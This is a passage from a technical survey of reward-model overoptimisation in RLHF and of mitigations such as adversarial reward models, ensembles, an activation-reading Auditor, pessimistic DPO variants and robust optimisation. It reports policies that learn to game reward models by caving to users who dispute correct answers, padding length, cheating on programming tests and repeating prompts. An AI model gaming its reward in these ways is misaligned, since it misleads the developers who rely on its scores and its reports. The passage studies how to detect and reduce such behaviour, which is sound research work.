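The adversarial policy's only purpose is to produce training data:

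1. The developer keeps the responses that pass the threshold and have an unusually large value of $r_1 - \lambda r_2$, at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for SFT responses.
2. Each one becomes the rejected side of a new pair. The chosen side is an SFT response to the same prompt that the first model scores above average.
3. A new reward model trains from scratch on the original data and about 1,000 of these pairs.
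4. The search starts again with the new reward model as its target. After two rounds, it no longer succeeded.

In the length example, suppose the first reward model's scores follow the straight line and the second's peak at 200 words. Both models fit the labels on responses of 50 to 150 words. Their scores differ most on very long responses, so the search finds those, and the next reward model learns from the new pairs that a 400-word response is worse than a 100-word one.

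The labels are right only if the second model's low score is right. Suppose its scores peak at 150 words, which fits the old labels equally well, and it gives a 240-word response a score of 60. The response's true quality is 160, better than any SFT response in the labelled range. Adv-RM could still label it as worse than a 110-word response, and the new reward model would learn to penalize an improvement.

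Bukharin and colleagues checked how often people agreed that the responses their method found were worse, using about 50 pairs for each of three large published reward models. People always agreed for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt. They agreed 83% of the time for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which gave high scores to long answers despite gibberish in the middle, and 79% of the time for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which overrated text without punctuation. The method's labels compare well with ordinary human labels, since InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another only 73% of the time. But the check did not cover the smaller reward models that Bukharin and colleagues later retrained.

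The search may also miss the failures that matter most. With $\lambda = 10$, a response that scores 0.1 on the first model and −3 on the second gets a search score of 30.1. A response that scores 4 and −2 gets only 24, although a policy trained on the first model would be far more likely to produce a response like the second. The search uses a large $\lambda$ to make sure that the responses it finds are bad. With equal weights on the two models, the share of responses that met a strict test of failure fell from 93% to 16%.

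### Longer training at three times the cost

The experiments with real preferences used reward models of 8 billion parameters to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. According to AI judges, the policy kept improving for two to three times as many steps with Adv-RM as with an ordinary reward model. In a simulation with a gold reward model, however, Adv-RM raised the policy's best score only slightly. Its main benefit was a smaller decline afterwards, so a developer who can tell when to stop training would gain little from it.

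The reward model's overall score on RewardBench rose from 83.3 to 84.0. Its score rose from 61.2 to 64.0 on difficult chat prompts and fell from 97.2 to 96.1 on easy ones. Bukharin and colleagues also used RewardBench to choose which training checkpoint to keep, so the overall gain of 0.7 points is weak evidence of improvement. The results do suggest that the added pairs did no serious harm to ordinary judgements.

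Ordinary RLHF took 224 GPU-hours, 32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Each round of Adv-RM adds another reward model and an adversarial policy that takes as many GPU-hours to train as the real one, so two rounds bring the total to 672. If a GPU-hour costs $2, the extra 448 hours cost about $900, enough for 900 human labels at the earlier estimate of $1 each. The paper doesn't test whether 900 labels on the policy's own high-scoring responses would help more than the two rounds of Adv-RM.

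Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the found responses are too similar, so the reward model overfits to them. This is plausible, because reinforcement learning tends to settle on whatever trick works. If most of the rejected responses lack punctuation, the reward model can rank those pairs correctly by relying on full stops, and more such pairs only strengthen that reliance. Every added pair also favours an SFT response over an unusual one, so too many could teach the reward model to score anything unlike the SFT model's output as bad, which would stop the policy from improving on that output.

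A smaller intervention may avoid some of this. *HARVE* (2026) leaves most of the reward model untouched and edits only the vector $w$ that turns its internal representation of a response into a score. From a small set of matched good and exploitative responses, the method identifies directions in the representation that go with exploitation, and removes the part of $w$ that lies along them:

$$w' = w - P w$$

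where $P$ is the projection onto those directions. Across eight reward models, this improved robustness more than fine-tuning did. It still covers only the kinds of failure that somebody has already collected.

### What disagreement says about quality

Adv-RM treats strong disagreement between reward models as a sign of a bad response. Bukharin and colleagues tested this in their simulation by comparing disagreement with the gold score. The correlation was −0.05 for ordinary SFT responses, so disagreement was almost unrelated to quality. For the adversarial policy's responses it was −0.70, so disagreement accounted for about half of the variation in quality.

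The second figure partly reflects how the search works. The first model scored both sets of responses similarly, so a wide gap between the two models' scores on an adversarial response mostly means that the second model gave it a low score, which is what the search was looking for. A policy trained in the usual way may drift towards bad responses on which the gap is small.

These correlations also matter for the more common practice of using several reward models as an ensemble, combining their scores while the policy trains. The simplest rule averages the scores. A more cautious one subtracts a multiple of their standard deviation from the average, so a response loses reward when the models disagree about it. Early in training, when most responses still resemble the SFT model's, this penalty would mainly add noise. It should help more once some responses become extreme. A penalty that starts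 only when disagreement exceeds its normal range, like the filter in Adv-RM, would fit the evidence better than one that applies to every response.

The rule for combining reward models' scores seems to matter little. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tried the average, the median, the minimum and the average minus the standard deviation. The differences were small, and the average was usually the best or close to it. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) used five reward models to pick the best of 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The average picked a correct answer for 12 problems, a rule that penalized disagreement did so for 13, and the best single model for 9. They also cite Gleave and Irving, who found only a weak relation between a reward model's estimated uncertainty and its actual error.

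Cautious rules can also fail because the zero point of each model's scores is arbitrary for each prompt. One model may score every response to a prompt three points higher than another does. The minimum would then always come from the same model, and the standard deviation would measure an arbitrary offset. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

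### Why the members of an ensemble have to differ

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google tested how different the reward models in an ensemble need to be. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data. All 25 reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs. But outside that data, two models with different pretraining picked different best responses from a set of 16 more than half the time.

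An ensemble of models with different pretraining was also more useful. When 3-billion-parameter reward models were used to pick the best of several Reddit summaries, a larger reward model scored the pick higher than the SFT model's summary 90.0% of the time for separately pretrained ensembles, 87.3% for ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, and 85.3% for single models. Overoptimisation during policy training was also most common with single models and least common with separately pretrained ensembles. Few developers can afford to pretrain a language model five times, so the members of most ensembles differ only in fine-tuning.

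Even the better ensembles failed to prevent some exploits. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies for helpfulness, about half of the policies' answers were lists, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more from the source. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, since a vague statement is harder to get wrong. In each case, every member of the ensemble rewarded the change. The members had learned the same weak preference from the same data and extended it in the same direction, just as both straight lines in the length example score 400 words above 200.

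### Errors that every reward model shares

Afrin and Shihab make this limit precise. Suppose that each of $J$ reward models makes an error consisting of a shared part $c$ and an independent part $u_j$ of its own. Then

$$\text{variance of the average's error} = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

Averaging the models' predictions reduces their independent errors but not the error they share, while their disagreement depends only on the independent errors. If five models each have an error variance of 1 and their errors are fully independent, their average has an error variance of 0.2 and their expected disagreement is 0.8. If 60% of the variance is shared, the average's error variance rises to 0.68 and the expected disagreement falls to 0.32, so the ensemble looks more certain even though it is less reliable.

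Analyzing the scores cannot reveal the error that all the models share. Adding any amount to each response's true quality and subtracting it from every model's error leaves the scores unchanged, so only outside evidence about quality can show which version is right. A larger ensemble doesn't help either. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble with a shared bias grows, the resulting policy converges to the one that is best for the biased average. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes that a reward model should give each response a distribution of possible scores instead of a single number, but that distribution can also be confidently wrong if the labels behind it all err in the same direction.

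Shared errors appear to be large in practice. Afrin and Shihab estimated that a panel of four reward models was worth only about 1.5 independent ones. They measured errors against another learned judge, whose mistakes look the same as errors shared by the panel, so the true figure may be somewhat higher.

Adv-RM has the same limitation, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. Its search gets no reward for finding a response that both reward models overrate. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had already warned that some bad behaviour might affect several reward functions together.

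A separate team's results are consistent with this. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, tested Adv-RM and an ensemble on three known exploits: giving in to a user who disputes a correct answer, writing too much, and passing programming tests by cheating. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training | Gives in to the user | Summary length (tokens) | Cheats on tests |
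|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| PPO, ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| PPO, average of an ensemble | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% |
| PPO, Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| PPO, reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| PPO with the Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

Adv-RM substantially reduced each problem but did only slightly better than the ensemble, and the policy still cheated on more than a third of the programming tasks. Beigi and colleagues attribute this shortfall to biases that both reward models share. Adv-RM was a baseline here, so it may also have had less tuning.

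The last two rows come from the method Beigi and colleagues propose. A "Hacker" policy is trained to get high scores from a fixed reward model, while an "Auditor", a small classifier that reads the reward model's internal activations, is trained to recognise the Hacker's exploits. The Auditor then reduces the reward for suspicious responses during ordinary training. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's responses beat Adv-RM on all three exploits, perhaps because the Hacker is trained to maximise its score, as a real policy is.

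Beigi and colleagues attribute the Auditor's further advantage to continuous monitoring and call retraining a one-time fix. But they freeze the Auditor during policy training too, so this difference can't be the whole explanation. The Auditor may have benefited more from outside evidence, since its examples of good responses had passed a task-specific check. Developers have no such check for most open-ended requests.

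### Finding failures without a second reward model

Other methods label a found response by how it was produced. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) uses two policies, one trained on the preference data and the other on the same data with the labels reversed. The first writes responses that should be good, choosing from its likely next words the ones the reward model scores lowest, and the second writes responses that should be bad, choosing the likely words the reward model scores highest. The method adds a response to the training data with the corrected label if a supposedly good response scores below the original rejected one, or a supposedly bad response scores above the original preferred one.

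This search finds responses that the reward model underrates as well as those it overrates, and it does not depend on disagreement. Retraining on the failures made reward models more robust on average to padding, repetition, capital letters and misspellings, with similar accuracy on normal pairs. It shrinks the blind spot but does not remove it, because both policies learned from the same preferences as the reward model. If the labels favour long answers, the policy that should write good responses will also write long ones. Pathmanathan and Huang point out that a developer could have people label the responses the search finds, which would bring back the human reviewer of the early proposals.

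Deliberate damage gives a more dependable label, since random typing errors rarely improve a response. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, combined several kinds of damage in training reward models and two types of search-engine model. One kind makes crude edits to letters and words, another swaps in tokens chosen to raise the score, and a third inserts an unrelated sentence. For a damaged copy $\tilde y$ of a response $y$, they add the penalty

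$$\max\big(0,\; r(x,\tilde y) - r(x,y)\big)^2$$

which is zero unless the damage raises the score. The combined method also trains on small changes to the numbers that represent each token, chosen to make the reward model's ranking worse.

They then attacked reward models of 3 billion parameters, allowing up to 512 steps of edits. The first three attacks in the table counted as successful if an edited bad response outscored the good one, and the last if the insertion raised a good response's score at all.

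| Attack | Success, ordinary training | Success, combined training |
|---|---|---|
| Crude edits | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Token swaps chosen to raise the score | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Plausible word swaps (not used in training) | 99.3% | 97.0% |
| Inserted sentence | 2.3% | 0.03% |

Training helped most against the kinds of damage it included. Plausible word swaps still nearly always succeeded, though they took an average of 83 steps instead of 49. Across all the models in the study, those that were robust to edits were often not robust to inserted sentences, and vice versa. Among three published reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs, the largest was the most vulnerable to inserted sentences.

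Tamber and colleagues also used the 8-billion-parameter reward models to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The policy trained with the combined method had a lower KL divergence per token than the one trained with the ordinary reward model, and an AI judge preferred its responses more often. The margin was small but statistically significant, at 46.3% to 42.6% with the weaker of two KL penalties and 46.1% to 39.9% with the stronger.

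Lower divergence alone doesn't explain the preference, because strengthening the KL penalty with the ordinary reward model reduced the policy's win rate against the original Llama model from 55.5% to 52.5%. That drop is also no sign that the policy trained with the ordinary reward model had passed its peak, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether combined training prevents a later collapse. The experiment included neither Adv-RM nor human judges.

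The same study gives a reason to doubt any claim that a reward model has no failures left. When Tamber and colleagues attacked a search model with fewer steps and candidates, adversarial training seemed to help much more than it did against a longer attack. Adv-RM stopped after two rounds because its own search no longer succeeded, but a longer search or a different second reward model might have found more failures.

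## What is gained by assuming the worst plausible reward model?

A finite set of preference pairs never singles out one reward model. Many fit the labels almost equally well, yet disagree about responses unlike the labelled ones. Ordinary training takes the best-fitting reward model and ignores the rest. Pessimistic training keeps every reward model that fits nearly as well as the best one, and chooses the policy with the largest worst-case gain over some baseline policy:

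$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}_\zeta}\;G(\pi,r), \qquad G(\pi,r) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}[r(x,y)]$$

The plausible set $\mathcal{R}_\zeta$ contains every reward model $r$ whose ranking loss $\mathcal{L}(r)$ on the preference pairs is within $\zeta$ of the minimum. The formula subtracts the baseline's reward because preference data only reveals differences between rewards.

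Suppose two reward models are plausible. Compared with the baseline, response X gains 4 points under one and loses 1 under the other, while response Y gains 1 under both. X has the higher average gain (1.5 against 1), but Y does better in the worst case, where it gains 1 point and X loses 1.

In the length example, the labels cover 50 to 150 words, and any peak in quality at 150 words or more fits them. Suppose the plausible reward models all rise by one point per word up to some such peak and then fall at the same rate. The model that peaks at 150 gives long responses the lowest reward, so the best worst-case choice is 150 words, with a guaranteed gain of 50 over a 100-word baseline. A response at the true peak of 200 words would gain 100. Assuming the worst therefore gives up half of the possible improvement, but it stops the policy at the edge of the labelled range. Choosing a KL penalty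 that did the same would require knowing where quality peaks.

The protection depends on which reward models the developer considers. If the developer considers only linear models, every plausible one gives longer responses higher reward, so even the worst case favours 400 words.

### From a constraint to a penalty

Searching a constrained set of neural networks is impractical, so working methods replace the constraint with a penalty. For a fixed policy, the inner problem is to minimise $G(\pi,r)$ while keeping $\mathcal{L}(r) - \mathcal{L}(\hat r) \leq \zeta$, where $\hat r$ is the best-fitting reward model. An equivalent form is

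$$\min_r\;\max_{\lambda\geq 0}\;\; G(\pi,r) + \lambda\big(\mathcal{L}(r) - \mathcal{L}(\hat r) - \zeta\big)$$

If $r$ breaks the constraint, the bracket is positive and a large $\lambda$ makes the total infinite, so the minimisation avoids it. If $r$ satisfies the constraint, the best $\lambda$ leaves only $G$. When the set of reward models is convex, the order of the two operations generally makes no difference. With $\lambda$ fixed at its best value, $\mathcal{L}(\hat r)$ and $\zeta$ no longer affect the choice of $r$. Dividing by $\lambda$ and writing $\eta = 1/\lambda$ gives

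$$\min_r\;\; \eta\,G(\pi,r) + \mathcal{L}(r)$$

In the example, the second reward model lowers X's gain by 5 points, so the minimisation selects it only if it raises the average loss by less than $5\eta$, which is 0.025 when $\eta = 0.005$. For comparison, a reward model that scores all responses equally has a loss of 0.69. A larger $\eta$ means a wider plausible set. The exact match between $\eta$ and $\zeta$ changes with the policy, but developers use one fixed value, so the penalised problem only approximates the original.

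### How an SFT loss acts as pessimism

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, showed that this game can reduce to a very simple loss. They add the usual KL penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{r}\;\; \eta\Big(G(\pi,r) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big) + \mathcal{L}(r)$$

The derivation starts by swapping the maximum and the minimum. From there it follows the calculation that reduced the adversarial game without human pairs to fine-tuning on the exemplars, with the baseline's responses $y'$ in their place. The ranking loss $\mathcal{L}(r)$ turns into the DPO loss, and up to a constant the objective becomes

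$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)\;-\;\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\big]$$

The second term is an SFT loss on the baseline's responses. Liu and colleagues use the dataset's preferred responses as the baseline, so their method, Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO), is DPO plus fine-tuning on those responses. It needs no separate reward model or inner game.

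In one example, three responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The data contains one pair, in which $a$ beats $b$. Any policy that never produces $b$ and sometimes produces $a$ minimises the DPO loss, including one that produces the worst response, $c$, half the time. The SFT term rules out such policies by pushing the probability of $a$ to one. It would also push the probability of an unlabelled response to zero, even if that response were better than $a$.

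The guarantee compares the trained policy $\hat\pi$ with any policy $\pi$ that the data covers well. It assumes that the reward class contains the true reward $r^*$ and that rewards lie between 0 and $R$. Swapping the maximum and minimum also requires the reward class to be compact and the objective to behave like a convex function of the reward.

The core of the proof is short. The true reward is one of the candidates in the inner minimum, so the worst-case value of $\hat\pi$ cannot exceed its value under $r^*$. By construction, no competitor has a higher worst-case value than $\hat\pi$. Leaving out the KL terms, these two facts give

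$$\eta\big[G(\pi,r^*) - G(\hat\pi,r^*)\big] \;\leq\; \max_r\Big\{\eta\big[G(\pi,r^*) - G(\pi,r)\big] - \big[\mathcal{L}(r) - \mathcal{L}(r^*)\big]\Big\}$$

The right side depends only on errors about the competitor, so responses that a reward model overrates elsewhere cannot enlarge it. Let $e$ be a reward model's typical error on the labelled pairs. If the data covers the competitor, the error about the competitor is at most $Ce$ for some coefficient $C$, while the excess loss is at least $ce^2$ for some constant $c$. Since $\eta Ce - ce^2$ is at most $\eta^2C^2/4c$, dividing by $\eta$ limits the shortfall to $\eta C^2/4c$. Sampling error adds a term that grows as $\eta$ shrinks. With $N$ pairs, setting $\eta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt N$ balances the two terms, and the shortfall also shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$.

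With the coefficient $C$, the data only has to cover one good policy, whereas the similar coefficient in the bound by Tang and colleagues measures how well the data covers the trained policy, which can end up far from the data.

The full bound also contains a factor of $(1+e^R)^2$, which is about 22,000 for rewards between 0 and 5. Even with $C = 1$ and a very simple reward class, the bound would give no guarantee with fewer than about 30 million pairs. The theorem explains why the method should help, but it can't be used to predict results on real datasets.

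### Results and later versions

Liu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models with and without the SFT term, using $\eta = 0.005$. GPT-4 preferred RPO to DPO in 56% and 54% of 150 comparisons, which chance could easily explain. On AlpacaEval 2, RPO raised the length-corrected win rate from 21.2% to 23.3% for one model and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the other. The preferred responses also stayed more probable during training with RPO than with DPO, but this is weak evidence of less overoptimisation because the SFT term directly rewards making those responses probable.

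The same team later addressed a different weakness of DPO. If one response in a pair deserves a 9 and the other an 8, DPO still learns to avoid the one that deserves an 8. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs*, add a target score to the prompt and use each pair twice, once with each response's score as the target. The response whose score matches the target is treated as the better one. They prove a guarantee of the same form for this method combined with an SFT term, but the method requires a judge's score for every response.

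Other papers apply pessimism at different points. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the lowest of the rewards implied by several DPO-style policies. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses the worst case over linear reward models near the best fit to analyse its method. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to best-of-$n$ sampling. It subtracts a penalty from each response's score, proportional to the difference between two networks' outputs for that response.

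### Two errors that thin data causes

Rashidinejad and Tian (2025), in *Sail into the Headwind*, distinguish two ways in which rarely compared responses mislead training. In Type I reward hacking, a poor response looks good by chance, and the policy learns to produce it. In Type II, a good response looks bad by chance, and a policy that already produced it gets worse. Both can happen even when labellers are careful. They point out that if one response's reward is one point lower than another's, the Bradley–Terry model still gives it a 27% chance of winning, and the data may contain only one comparison of the two.

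DPO and several of its variants are provably vulnerable to both errors. In a problem with three possible responses, there is at least a 10% chance that one unlucky comparison makes the trained policy fall short of the best one by more than 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The divergence between the reference model and the best policy is bounded in this problem, so keeping the trained policy close to the reference is not enough to prevent the failure. Adding an SFT loss to DPO does not prevent Type II errors either.

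Their remedy for Type I, called POWER, uses the same worst-case game as RPO but replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied outputs, weighted by the inverse of response length. Its loss compares log-probabilities per token and adds a per-token SFT term. POWER finds the best policy in the Type I example but still fails in the Type II example, losing more than 0.2, because a pessimistic method has no basis for favoring a good response that the data barely covers.

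For Type II, the labels change during training. Each label starts at 1, which means the winner is certainly better, and moves towards the value at which the pair would stop changing the policy. For a pair with a unanimous verdict, that value is the policy's current prediction. Suppose the policy initially gives the winner a 30% chance. If the pair is rare, its label might fall by 10 for every point by which the score gap grows, and the prediction then settles at about 31%. For a pair 100 times as common, the label falls by only 0.1 per point, and the prediction settles at about 79%. The policy therefore learns from well-supported verdicts and mostly ignores isolated ones. In real preference data, almost every response occurs only once, so a verdict can only be well supported if similar pairs push the policy in the same direction.

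The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama 3 8B models. In the first and third columns, the preference pairs came from existing datasets. In the other columns, the starting model wrote the responses and a reward model ranked them.

| Method | Helpsteer2, existing pairs | Helpsteer2, own responses | UltraFeedback, existing pairs | UltraFeedback, own responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
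| DPO | 18.5% | 40.9% | 22.5% | 44.2% |
| DPO with SFT loss | 18.3% | 39.9% | 19.1% | 46.0% |
| SimPO | 25.4% | 43.2% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| POWER | 29.6% | 43.5% | 23.7% | 46.9% |
| POWER with changing labels | 31.5% | 47.2% | 27.0% | 49.0% |

DPO with an SFT loss, used here only as a baseline, did worse than plain DPO in three of the four settings, which casts some doubt on the small gains that Liu and colleagues reported.

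POWER beat DPO in all four settings, but pessimism may not be the main reason. SimPO, a variant of DPO, compares log-probabilities per token as POWER does, but has no pessimistic term. POWER without changing labels beat SimPO by 4.2 and 3.7 points in two settings and roughly matched it in the other two. Adding the changing labels gave a more consistent improvement of 2 to 4 points in every setting. Rashidinejad and Tian argue that their method helps most when the pairs come from other models. This holds for Helpsteer2, where the gain over DPO was 13.0 points with existing pairs and 6.3 with the model's own responses, but not for UltraFeedback (4.5 and 4.8).

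### PbPO: pessimism with new labels

The methods so far use a fixed dataset. PbPO, introduced in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2026), combines the worst-case game with repeated collection of new labels. In each episode, the baseline is the policy from the previous episode.

An episode begins with exploration. PbPO trains a second policy, the enhancer, to write responses that differ from the baseline's in ways the data has rarely tested. The measure of novelty is

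$$\Big\|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(y_0)-\phi(y_1)\big]\Big\|^2_{\Sigma^{-1}}, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda_0 I + \sum_{\text{past pairs}} (\phi_0-\phi_1)(\phi_0-\phi_1)^\top$$

where $\phi$ turns a response into a list of features, $y_0$ comes from the enhancer, $y_1$ comes from the baseline, and $\lambda_0$ is a small constant. If 100 past pairs differed by one unit in length and only one pair differed by one unit in tone, a new difference in tone counts about 100 times as much as an equal difference in length. The enhancer's response and the baseline's response then form a pair, and a judge labels it.

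The second step trains the main policy to maximise its worst-case gain over the previous policy, across all reward models that fit the accumulated labels nearly as well as the best-fitting one. The enhancer looks for responses whose quality is uncertain, while the main policy avoids relying on them.

Jia measures success by regret, the total shortfall from the best policy over $K$ episodes. If the reward is a linear function of $d$ known features, regret is at most of order $\kappa d\sqrt K$, apart from logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per episode therefore falls as $1/\sqrt K$, so halving it takes four times as many labels. No algorithm can do better than order $d\sqrt K$. The factor $\kappa$ reflects how little a comparison reveals when one response is much better, and is about 150 for reward differences of up to 5 points. If the reward is a sum over the $H$ tokens of a response,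 the upper bound grows to $\kappa dH^{3/2}\sqrt K$, and the lower bound is $dH\sqrt K$. Jia calls these bounds nearly optimal, which is fair for the dependence on $K$ but not for the constants.

The practical version of PbPO replaces the plausible set with a penalty and alternates gradient steps on the policy and the reward model, which is a single trainable layer on a frozen language model. It uses new annotation from GPT-4, which supplies 32 labels in each of 300 episodes, or 9,600 in total.

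The table gives average accuracy on five tests of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics.

| Method | LLaMA2-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 48.4% | 63.6% |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | 49.7% | 65.9% |
| Online DPO | 50.8% | 67.2% |
| Online PPO | 49.9% | 67.6% |
| PbPO, 100 episodes | 52.7% | 69.0% |
| PbPO, 300 episodes | 57.1% | 71.8% |
| PbPO, 300 episodes, token-level reward | 57.6% | 72.4% |

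These are large gains, and PbPO outperformed the online methods after a third as many episodes. An ablation gives more direct evidence about pessimism. Jia trained the reward model in the ordinary way on the new labels, then trained the policy against it. Results were clearly worse, and the drop was larger than when the enhancer was removed. However, the tests have fixed correct answers, so they don't measure the quality of open-ended responses or show whether the policy overoptimised the reward model.

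### The formal link to adversarial preference optimisation

PbPO's reward-model step closely resembles the one in *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (APO). With $\lambda$ as the weight on the ranking loss and $\pi_{k-1}$ as the previous policy, the two problems are

$$\text{PbPO:}\quad \min_r\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{k-1}}[r(x,y)] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}(r)$$

$$\text{APO:}\quad \min_r\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{exemplars}}[r(x,y)] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}(r)$$

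Replacing the previous policy with the exemplars turns the first objective into the second. The original constraints also match, since both cap the ranking loss. The reward model in APO's game is therefore the plausible one that gives the policy the smallest lead over the exemplars.

Changing the baseline can reverse the choice between X and Y. Suppose an exemplar beats the old baseline by 5 points under the first reward model in the earlier example and loses to it by 1 under the second. Measured against the exemplar, X has gains of −1 and 0, and Y has gains of −4 and 2. X now has the better worst case because it resembles the exemplar, so their rewards rise and fall together across the two models. PbPO's baseline makes the policy cautious about changing its current behaviour, while APO's pulls it towards the exemplars, whether or not they are good.

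The guarantees of the other methods don't carry over to APO, even though it shares their form. The theorem by Liu and colleagues requires the preference data to cover the baseline, but APO's exemplars and its human pairs come from different models. Jia's regret bounds require new labels in every episode, and APO doesn't collect them. APO also replaces the plain difference in scores with a ranking loss before training, so its reward-model step differs from the one above.

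If the policy reached its optimum for every reward model and the maximum and minimum could validly be swapped, the derivation by Liu and colleagues would turn APO's game into DPO on the human pairs plus an SFT loss on the exemplars. A useful experiment would be to train on this combined loss, which uses the same data and needs no alternating rounds. If it performed as well as APO, the adversarial training would be unnecessary.

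### Guarding against shifted data

Distributionally robust optimisation places the uncertainty in the data instead of the reward model. It trains the policy on the worst distribution within some distance $\rho$ of the preference data:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{P:\;D(P,\,P_{\text{data}})\leq\rho}\;\;\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\text{DPO loss}\big]$$

Assuming the worst helps with a policy's new responses only if the worst-case distribution can vary the responses, and in most versions it can't. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) guards against a different mix of prompts. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) varies only the labels, on the grounds that more data reduces uncertainty about prompts and responses but not about people's preferences. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, vary the prompts, the labels and the shares of different groups, but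 not the response pairs, because an existing dataset fixes them. All three address real shifts, but not the one between the responses in the preference data and the policy's current outputs.

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) allows everything to vary, including the responses. One version, KLDPO, measures distance by KL divergence. In effect, it gives more weight to existing pairs with high loss, so it cannot represent a kind of response that is missing from the data. The other, WDPO, uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the data points would have to move. It can represent slightly altered responses, and in practice it penalises a loss that changes steeply with its inputs.

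A robust method protects against a shift only if its set of distributions is large enough to contain that shift. In the A and B example, the policy's pairs lie about 2.7 nats from the labelled ones. A KL set of that radius also contains every distribution that puts all its weight on one fifteenth of the labelled pairs. Training would therefore have to account for the fifteenth with the highest loss, which in noisy data may consist largely of mislabelled pairs. The theory behind WDPO's penalty instead uses a radius that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ pairs. That suits sampling error, but the shift caused by training a policy doesn't shrink when the developer collects more data of the old kind.

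Robust training can reduce accuracy when the data has not shifted. Jian and Yang measured how often each method ranked pairs correctly on a benchmark built from short texts about emotions. With a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, WDPO scored 84.9% to DPO's 86.9% on unshifted data, but led by 84.2% to 82.6% when groups, prompts and labels all shifted. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, WDPO trailed DPO by 1.2 points without a shift and by 0.7 with one. TPO showed no such loss in their tests, and with the Qwen model it scored 87.0% without a shift and 85.3% with one.

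Xu and colleagues found the same pattern. DPO did best when the test preferences matched the training preferences, and the robust methods did better as the two diverged. In theory, their methods learn more slowly. The error shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes 16 times as much data instead of four. The slower rate may only reflect the method of proof. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) proves a faster rate for a related method and concludes that robustness does not require slower learning.

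KLDPO's largest gains may come mostly from avoiding damage that a poorly suited DPO run caused. For Llama 3.1 8B, KLDPO raised the score on a test of following instructions from 62% to as much as 75%, and on mathematics from 3% to as much as 24%. But Jian and Yang trained the same model with plain DPO on other data and got 75.4% and 19.5%.

### When pessimism becomes timidity

The baseline has a gain of zero under every reward model, so the worst-case rule recommends no change if each alternative loses under at least one plausible reward model. The rule also doesn't account for how likely each plausible reward model is. If the developer is 95% sure of the reward model under which X gains 4 points, X has an expected gain of 3.75, but the rule still picks Y, which gains 1. Penalising reward models for poor fit reduces this problem, because an unlikely model then has to lower the gain by more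 to be chosen as the worst case.

Jian and Yang give an exact threshold for label uncertainty. If up to a fraction $\rho$ of the label's probability can flip, the ideal lead of the winner over the loser, measured as in DPO, is

$$M^* = \log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho} \quad\text{for } 0<\rho<\tfrac12, \qquad M^* = 0 \quad\text{for } \rho\geq\tfrac12$$

| Allowed flips, $\rho$ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.5 or more |
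|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal lead, in points | Unlimited | 4.6 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0 |

With no allowance for error, DPO pushes the reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses towards infinity. If the true gap is one point, setting $\rho$ to 0.27, the worse response's chance of winning a comparison, recovers that gap. Some pessimism therefore corrects DPO's overconfidence, but when $\rho$ is 0.5 or more, the policy ignores the preference label and keeps the reference model's relative probabilities.

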